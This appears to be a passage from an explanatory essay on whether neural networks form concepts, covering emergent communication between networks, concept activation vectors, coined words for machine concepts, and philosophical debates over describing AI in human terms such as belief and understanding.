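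Like symbols, the vectors are reusable, and one network can send them to another without sending a picture. But they are continuous rather than discrete. Guo and colleagues shifted each number at random by up to 0.1 during training so that nearby vectors would have similar effects. They also report no rule for combining the vectors for "apple" and "table" into one for "an apple on a table". The vectors are therefore better described as learned settings than as symbols. The experiment shows that a network can compress a category people give it into 20 numbers, but it doesn't test whether a network would form that category by itself.

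### Combining symbols

A few symbols can describe many situations, including new ones, if there is a rule for combining them. Suppose the objects are a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square, and a network names them "ab", "ac", "db" and "dc". The first letter gives the colour and the second the shape, so someone who knew the first three names could work out the fourth. If the network instead used "ab", "dc", "db" and "ac", every object would still have its own name and the network could still win every round, but the first letter would no longer give the colour.

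Topographic similarity, a common measure of this difference, is the correlation across pairs of objects between how much the objects differ and how much their messages differ. If we measure difference by counting the properties or letters that don't match, the correlation is 1 for the regular code and −0.5 for the scrambled one. Ben Zion and colleagues note that the measure can be unfair, because two quite different captions may describe the same picture. They also report that networks often invent codes whose parts don't combine by rule, and that researchers disagree about whether such a rule helps networks deal with new cases.

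The recent experiments leave little scope for combining tokens. Toquebiau and colleagues' networks send a single token at a time. Ochiai and colleagues' networks could form ten billion five-token sequences, but when two sizes of DINOv2 were paired, they used only about 91, few enough that each could serve as one long name.

Models that already know a human language can use its words or invent new ones. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) had vision-language models describe one of ten pictures to another model. When allowed only one word, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, invented a word in 14% of rounds with everyday photographs and 64% of rounds with computer-drawn scenes of simple solids. Qwen2-VL never did. When the limit was two words, invented words almost disappeared.

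Some of the invented words, such as "Surfdog" and "Laptopcat", join two English words into a description that a stranger could understand. Others, such as "Zylo", have no recognisable parts. When the researchers told GPT-4o to invent a concise language, its descriptions worked better than ordinary English for some pictures. With flags, the receiving model picked the right picture 89% of the time from descriptions of about ten characters, compared with 79% in English. But accuracy dropped sharply when the receiving model wasn't told that the sender was using an invented language.

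A caption's meaning depends on word order as well as word choice, but CLIP's training rarely requires it to tell "a dog chasing a cat" from "a cat chasing a dog". In 2022 Tristan Thrush and colleagues used Winoground to test whether models can make such distinctions. It contains 400 sets of two pictures and two captions, and the captions in each set use the same words in a different order. To solve a set, a model must score both correct pairings higher than either wrong one. A model that scored pairings at random would solve about one set in six. People solved most of the sets, but none of the models tested, including CLIP, did much better than chance.

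We can infer little from those results about newer vision-language models, which don't have to compress a whole caption into one vector. The experiment by Carmeli and colleagues with scenes of simple solids provides indirect evidence about these models. No single English word describes such a scene, and GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 50% with one word to 88% with up to five and 95% with up to 100. The model could evidently use several words together. But a list of the objects might be enough to tell ten different scenes apart, even if the receiver ignored which object was on the left. A stricter test would use scenes with the same objects in swapped positions. The captions should also be equally plausible, because a model can reject "the grass is eating the horse" without using the picture.

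### New words for machine concepts

If networks have concepts that English lacks, people could try to learn those concepts instead of describing them with the nearest English word. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining new words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that people want to teach machines. A useful word has to be general enough to apply in many situations but specific enough to convey something precise.

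They demonstrated the idea by adding new words to a language model's vocabulary. Training adjusts only the new word's vector, much as CATS Net adjusts its concept vectors while its weights stay fixed. One of their words controlled the length of the model's answers, and another made them more varied.

Later in 2025, Hewitt and co-workers extended the method to concepts such as flattery and incorrect answers, and asked the model to explain the new words in English. To check an explanation, they gave it to the model in place of the new word and measured whether it had the same effect. This is more informative than asking whether an explanation sounds right, because it tests how the explanation affects the model. Some explanations worked even though people would see no connection between their wording and the concept.

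In these examples, people chose a concept and then gave the model a word for it. The reverse would be to start with something a network already distinguishes, such as the "Elsewhere" features in DINOv2, and teach people to recognise it.

One objection is that once people can use a word for a machine's concept, the word no longer stands for that concept. Suppose people learn from examples to use "blim" for whatever activates the unit that responds to white ellipsoids and jets. They would then extend the word to new things by their own sense of similarity, perhaps to a long white vase that doesn't activate the unit. Borrowed words often change in this way, as "mutton" did after English took it from French.

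The objection doesn't make new words useless, because researchers can measure how much people's use of a word differs from the network's. They could ask people to sort a hundred new pictures into blims and others, and compare the answers with the unit's activations. If the two agreed on 95 pictures, the word would be a good guide to the unit, and the other five would show where it misleads. English speakers also share the word "chair", even though they may disagree about whether a stool is one.

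The proposal is more limited for patterns that people can't see, such as those in the altered pictures that lead a classifier to answer "cat". People could name such a pattern, but they would have to run the network to find out whether the name applied.

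## Describing networks in human terms

Most of the verbs we use to describe what a network does come from descriptions of people. A researcher may write that a classifier "recognises" dogs, that a sender "names" a picture or that a network "learned the concept of a dog". The researcher may be reporting a measurement or claiming that the network has something close to a mind, often in the same words.

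### One sentence at four strengths

"The network learned the concept of a dog" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| What the sentence may mean | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The network outputs "dog" for most pictures of dogs. | High accuracy on new labelled pictures, including dogs in unusual places |
| Pictures of dogs lie together in its representation. | Small distances between their vectors, even when the usual clues are missing |
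| A removable part of the network carries this sorting. | Removing the part ruins the sorting of dogs and changes little else |
| The network understands what dogs are. | Success at many different tasks that use the category, such as drawing conclusions about a dog |

Transfer learning offers some evidence about what a network has learned. Engineers take a network trained for one task and retrain part of it for another, often with few new pictures. Freiesleben argues that this would not work if the network had learned only quirks of its original training pictures. If a network trained on dogs and cats is a good starting point for recognising foxes, its layers respond to something more general than the lawns in the dog pictures. This doesn't show that the layers sort pictures by any concept people use.

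A method that Been Kim and colleagues published in 2018, testing with concept activation vectors, asks about a particular concept. Researchers collect pictures that show the concept and pictures that don't, and record a layer's activations for all of them. They then fit a simple classifier that separates the two sets. The direction v at right angles to the boundary is the concept's vector. To see whether the network uses it, they add a small amount ε of v to a picture's activations h and measure the change in the score for a class:

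score(h + εv) − score(h).

Freiesleben reports that the score for fire engines depended on colours such as red, and that one network's score for aprons depended on a direction for women. He also warns that if basketballs are the only orange things in the example pictures, the vector for "basketball" may really be a vector for "orange".

The same vector can help test the claim about a removable part. If v has length 1, replacing h with h − (h·v)v deletes whatever the layer encodes along v. If the network then fails on dogs but still separates cats from foxes, it uses that direction to classify dogs and for little else.

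Understanding is harder to test, but animal research offers a model. The psychologist Irene Pepperberg asked a parrot called Alex what was the same or different about two objects, such as their colour or shape, including objects he had never seen. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, uses this work to explain what having a concept might require. One proposal he cites is that nobody can have just one concept. To have "red", Alex would also need a contrasting colour and two contrasting shapes, and he would have to be able to combine colours with shapes but not one shape with another.

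A classifier outputs only class scores, so it can't take Alex's test, but a vision-language model can. If the model calls an animal a dalmatian and then puts it in the cat family, we have reason to doubt that it understands either word.

### Names that presuppose the answer

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about programmers who gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND". The name has no effect when the program runs, but it can lead people, including the programmer, to believe that the program understands. McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics". He suggested calling the part "G0034" instead and then trying to convince someone that G0034 carries out some part of understanding. McDermott spent three pages on misuse of the name "is a", according to Paine (2009), a blog post with the same title as McDermott's paper, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural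 Stupidity*. A programmer can store a link called "is a" from DALMATIAN to DOG, but what the program can conclude about dalmatians depends on how its other rules use the link.

Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, extends the complaint to modern AI, including the names of tests, such as a "reading comprehension" dataset. When programs scored higher than people on such tests, a headline announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading, although programs can sometimes score well by using statistical shortcuts. The name "object recognition" has a similar problem, since classifiers can sometimes give the right label after researchers have removed the object.

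Mitchell also objects to "learning", because a person who has learned something can use it in new situations and networks often can't. Freiesleben's account of transfer learning doesn't contradict this, since engineers who transfer a network usually train it further on examples of the new task. A person who has learned to recognise dogs in photographs can pick one out in a cartoon without further lessons. Mitchell's examples of poor transfer are at least five years old, and current systems handle far more new tasks without retraining, but her point about names doesn't depend on how good the systems are.

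McDermott's advice works well for single units. If we rename the "dog unit" "unit 212", we have to say which pictures activate it and what the network gets wrong without it. But a paper about hundreds of numbered units would be very hard to follow, and a name can also be a useful hypothesis. If we call a unit the "snow unit", we predict that it will respond to a snowman and not to a white tablecloth. The name becomes wishful when nobody tests such predictions.

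### Words that come from a kennel

Language models make the problem worse, because their output is already in human terms. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, recommends caution with words such as "knows" and "believes". By itself, a language model computes a probability for each possible next token in a text. After "The country to the south of Rwanda is", it gives "Burundi" a high probability. Shanahan argues that this is not the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. The model also gives "little" a high probability after "Twinkle, twinkle", where there is no fact to know.

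Shanahan doesn't think we can say a vision-language model has beliefs just because its words can match or fail to match a picture. If the model outputs "This is a picture of a dog", it may be relying on a kennel in the picture, because kennels and dogs often appear together. He says the relation between picture and words in these models is "mere correlation", whereas people's words are causally connected with the world. He would find it less problematic to talk of belief if the system checked its statements about a picture, perhaps with a person's help, and retrained on its mistakes.

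The contrast with causation is too sharp, because a dog can cause the word "dog" in a vision-language model too. Light from the dog reaches the camera, which produces the pixels that determine the output. The important question is which part of the picture the word depends on, and researchers can test this by masking the dog or removing the kennel. Shanahan says his concern may not apply to every system.

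### Only a probability

A more general deflationary view is that classifiers learn only P(Y | X), the probability of a label Y given an image X. Freiesleben and colleagues defended a view of this kind in 2022. The view follows naturally from how classifiers are trained, since cross-entropy is lowest when the network's outputs equal these probabilities.

Describing a network as only an estimator of probabilities doesn't rule out that it has a concept, and may even give a reason to expect one. Suppose a collection has 100 pictures of a dog beside a kennel, labelled "dog", and 100 pictures with neither, labelled "other". A network that responds to dogs and a network that responds only to kennels can both bring the loss close to zero. If 20 pictures of empty kennels, labelled "other", are then added, the kennel network can't distinguish them from the pictures with dogs, so its best output for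 every kennel is a "dog" probability of 100/120, or 0.83. Its average loss is then 0.25, while the dog network's loss stays near zero. In this larger collection, a network can estimate the probability well only if it separates dogs from kennels.

The view is right about two limits, however. Freiesleben notes that probabilities determine the best estimate only for images that have some probability of occurring. If the collection has no images of empty kennels, its probabilities don't determine the right output for one. Probabilities also don't show what would happen if something were changed. Freiesleben mentions a model under which buying a bird could make a person eligible for a loan. People with pets may repay more often, but buying a pet doesn't make anyone more reliable. Similarly, a collar in a picture makes it more likely that the animal is a dog, but putting a collar on a cat doesn't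 change what animal it is.

### Stand-ins for concepts

Boge's view that networks develop only proxies for concepts lies between "only statistics" and "real concepts". A colleague who votes for you at a meeting is your proxy there, but doesn't take over your other duties. Similarly, part of a network is a proxy for a concept, relative to a set of tasks, if it does everything the concept would do in those tasks but not in at least one other task. A proxy for "dog" might do everything the concept would do in sorting ordinary photographs, but not in working out that a dog behind a fence has legs.

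Boge has two reasons for not calling these proxies concepts. First, mental representation may require consciousness, and there is little evidence that current networks are conscious. He doesn't claim that machines could never be conscious, a view he says might count as "carbon chauvinism". Second, people can keep connecting a concept with new ones. A biology student may start with only a vague idea that epigenetics has to do with genetics, and later connect it with diabetes and antibiotics. He doubts that training on a single fixed loss can produce this flexibility.

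The argument about flexibility is more useful here because researchers can test it. It is also the argument that newer systems give more reason to doubt. Boge expected that training on several kinds of input, such as pictures and text, would make it easier to defend the claim that networks have concepts.

Boge's definition of a proxy is very permissive. When a reviewer asked whether an automatic door with an electric eye has a proxy for "person", Boge answered that it presumably does, but that its designers put it there, while networks develop proxies themselves. People's concepts also fail in some tasks, but we wouldn't normally say that a child who can't yet add negative numbers has only a proxy for addition. The difference between a concept and a proxy therefore has to lie in the kind of failure. Boge looks for missing links to related concepts, and for links to things that have no meaning,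 such as the faint noise that changes a classifier's answer.

Proxies are not always inferior. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to his questioner's movements. Boge describes the reverse case, an "Actually Smart Hans", in which a network succeeds by using reliable features that people have no concept for. Such a network may make better predictions than any scientist without being able to explain them.

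### When mental words predict well

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended mental vocabulary on practical grounds. Someone playing chess against a computer could try to predict its next move from its circuits or its program, but it is usually much easier to assume that it wants to win and will choose a good move. Dennett called this approach the intentional stance and held that any system whose behaviour it reliably predicts is a believer in the full sense of the word. Stephen Stich's critical essay *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes him as saying that some computers "undeniably are" intentional systems, whether or not any computer can be conscious.

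Shanahan accepts the stance as shorthand. People say their phone thinks they are in the car park, and this is harmless because nobody takes it literally. He worries that people may forget it is shorthand when they talk about language models.

A problem for Dennett is that the stance also works for a thermostat, which closes a switch because it "wants" the room to be at 65 degrees and "thinks" the room is colder. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett therefore asks for more than correct predictions. He says mental words should show something that behaviors have in common and that a description of the mechanism would miss. An animal looking for food moves in many different ways, in response to many sights and smells, and the search for food may be the only thing these movements have in common.

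Under this condition, if black spots on white explain every "dalmatian" that a network outputs, the word "concept" adds nothing to "it responds to spots". If the network also groups spotless puppies, pencil sketches and dogs seen from behind with ordinary dalmatians, there may be no simpler description than "it responds to dalmatians". The two descriptions make different predictions, so Dennett's standard can also count against using mental words. For the classifiers that answered "elephant" when shown a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, "it responds to texture" predicted the answer and "it has the concept of a cat" did not.

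### Abstraction from examples

Empiricist philosophers such as John Locke held that general ideas come from experience of particular things. Their critics asked how this could work, since every triangle anyone has seen has particular angles and the general idea of a triangle can't have all of them. In 2018 Cameron Buckner argued that convolutional networks show one way to form general ideas from particular examples, a process he called transformational abstraction.

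Suppose a unit detects the tip of a dog's ear, and its activations at four neighbouring positions are 0, 5, 0 and 0. If the dog moves slightly, they become 0, 0, 5 and 0. A later step keeps only the highest of the four, which is 5 both times, so the small movement doesn't change the result. The next layer combines such results for ears, eyes and fur, and small changes again have no effect on its output. After many layers, pictures of dogs in different positions can have similar vectors, although no layer stores a picture of a general dog.

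This is a good answer to the critics' "how" question, and it supports the claim that pictures of dogs can end up close together in a network's representation. It doesn't show that the network understands what dogs are. Keeping only the highest activation also discards some information about where the ear was, which may be part of why some networks handle overall form poorly. On the account of concepts based on Alex, having a concept requires more than grouping everything with a beak. According to Freiesleben, Buckner doesn't claim that the abstractions are human concepts or that single units store them.

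### The opposite error

People can also describe networks in terms that are too modest. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan denies having meant, as many readers thought, that a language model is "just" a next-token predictor and so can't have beliefs. He asks when it is appropriate to use a word like "belief", and he thinks caution becomes less necessary as systems gain abilities. A simple chatbot can't look to see whether a pot is full of water. A system that takes pictures, runs code or controls a robot is closer to the situations in which people normally talk about beliefs, and many current systems do at least the first two. An ordinary image classifier is much further from those situations, since it can't take a second look.

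Boge points out that the human body is, in biochemical terms, just a very complex molecule, but it can do things that simpler molecules can't. Describing something as "just" its mechanism, even correctly, doesn't settle which abilities that mechanism produces. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating large language models as human, similarly holds that one can resist interpreting models as human-like without ruling out artificial minds in principle.

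Another form of the error is to hold networks to standards that people don't meet. In one adversarial example that Freiesleben describes, faint noise led a network to classify a panda as a gibbon. This mistake alone doesn't show that the network lacked a concept of pandas. People see two equal lines as unequal when arrowheads at their ends point in opposite directions, yet they still have the concept of length. The researchers also designed the noise for that network, and people rarely face pictures designed to exploit their own visual system. Freiesleben makes the better argument that the mistake reveals how the network weighs its clues, because the animal's shape should have outweighed any gibbon-like texture.

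*Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) discusses a 2023 article by Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, who argue that there is remarkably weak evidence that networks recognise objects as people do, even where the two are similarly accurate. They recommend severe testing, in which a claim gains support only from tests that it would probably have failed if it were false. The same rule should apply to claims that networks and people differ. A network's failure to find a dog in a tiny, blurred picture is little evidence of a difference if people can't find it either.

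### How common human-like wording is

*AnthroScore* (2024) introduced a way to measure how human-like the descriptions of a system are. A program hides the system's name in a sentence and uses a language model to estimate which pronouns would fit the gap. The score is

log [ P(human pronouns) / P(non-human pronouns) ].

If "he" or "she" is three times as likely as "it", the score is log 3, or 1.1. By this measure, news headlines described AI in more human terms than the abstracts of research papers did. This held when the comparison included only papers that news articles cited.

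Anthropomorphic language is also becoming more common in research papers. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) counted abstracts with at least one sentence that scored above zero for anthropomorphism. Their share rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. Among papers that mention large language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%.

Part of such a rise could come from longer abstracts. If every sentence about a system had a 5% chance of scoring above zero, an abstract with eight such sentences would count 34% of the time, and one with ten would count 40% of the time. The measure also doesn't assess accuracy, since a sentence can describe a system in human terms and still report a result correctly.

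These studies measure texts and don't test how the wording affects readers. Mitchell thinks that human-like shorthand can mislead the public and even influence how experts think about their own systems, but she supports this only with examples. According to the 2026 overview, human-like cues in a system's language can shape what its users believe about it. Those users are talking to a chatbot, though, and a headline may affect its readers differently. One could test the effect on readers by giving two groups the same results, one with the sentence "the network knows what a dog is" and the other with "the network labelled 95% of dog pictures correctly", and asking both to predict how well the network does on silhouettes. If the first group expected much higher scores than the second, the wording would have misled them.

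### Acquiring a language or inventing one

The two usual descriptions of how vision networks handle categories both compare the network to a person. Saying that a network "acquires a language" compares it to a child who joins a community of speakers. But a classifier has no one to talk to, and even CVCL, which was trained on a child's video and speech, can't ask for anything or be corrected by a parent. Saying that a network "invents its own language" seems to respect the difference more, but it compares the network to someone who has something to say and no words for it, much like the child in Augustine's account.

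If a report on the signalling games describes only the tokens, the reward and the success rate, readers will naturally ask whether the tokens depend on the kind of object or only on brightness. Readers can easily assume that the tokens are words if the report says the networks "invented a language".

"Language" would be a better description if the networks used the same tokens for many purposes, as people use "dog" to warn, ask, joke and correct one another. Shanahan makes a similar point about SayCan, a robot system from 2022. When a user tells the robot to clear up a spill, a language model estimates how useful each possible action would be, such as finding a sponge, and a separate module uses the robot's sensors to estimate whether the action is feasible. Words help guide what the robot does in the real world, but it uses them only to turn an instruction into an action.
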